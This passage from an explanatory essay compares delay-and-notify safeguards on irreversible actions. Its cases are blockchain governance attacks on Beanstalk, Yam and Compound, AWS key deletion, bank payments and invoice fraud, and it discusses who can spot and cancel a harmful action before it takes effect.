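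| Compound, 2024 | nobody, once the vote had passed | the whole proposal | the proposal would take effect | withdrawn after a deal |
| AWS encryption keys | authorised users | log entries and failing software | AWS deletes the key | no published measurement |
| Railway volumes | the customer | a pending deletion | Railway deletes the data | no published measurement |
| British bank payments | the bank and its customer | the payment and the reason for suspicion | the bank must decide | no published measurement |
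| iPhone account changes | the owner | often only that the phone is missing | no change without a second scan | no published measurement |

Beanstalk had the safest default of the three blockchain cases, since a proposal without votes could never take effect, but it lost the most because the attacker could supply the votes. Yam's proposal could have gone through if the team had done nothing, but someone recognised the danger and had the power to cancel it. Yam's team may have had less time than Beanstalk's developers, so the length of the wait doesn't explain the difference.

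The company's payment is less visible than any of the blockchain proposals, which strangers could inspect. Unlike the encryption key, it has no built-in warning, because nothing stops working while a fraudulent payment is pending. A fake invoice harms nobody until the money has gone, so people outside the accounts department have no reason to look. The gate can notify the employee who supposedly ordered the goods, who may know at once that nobody did.
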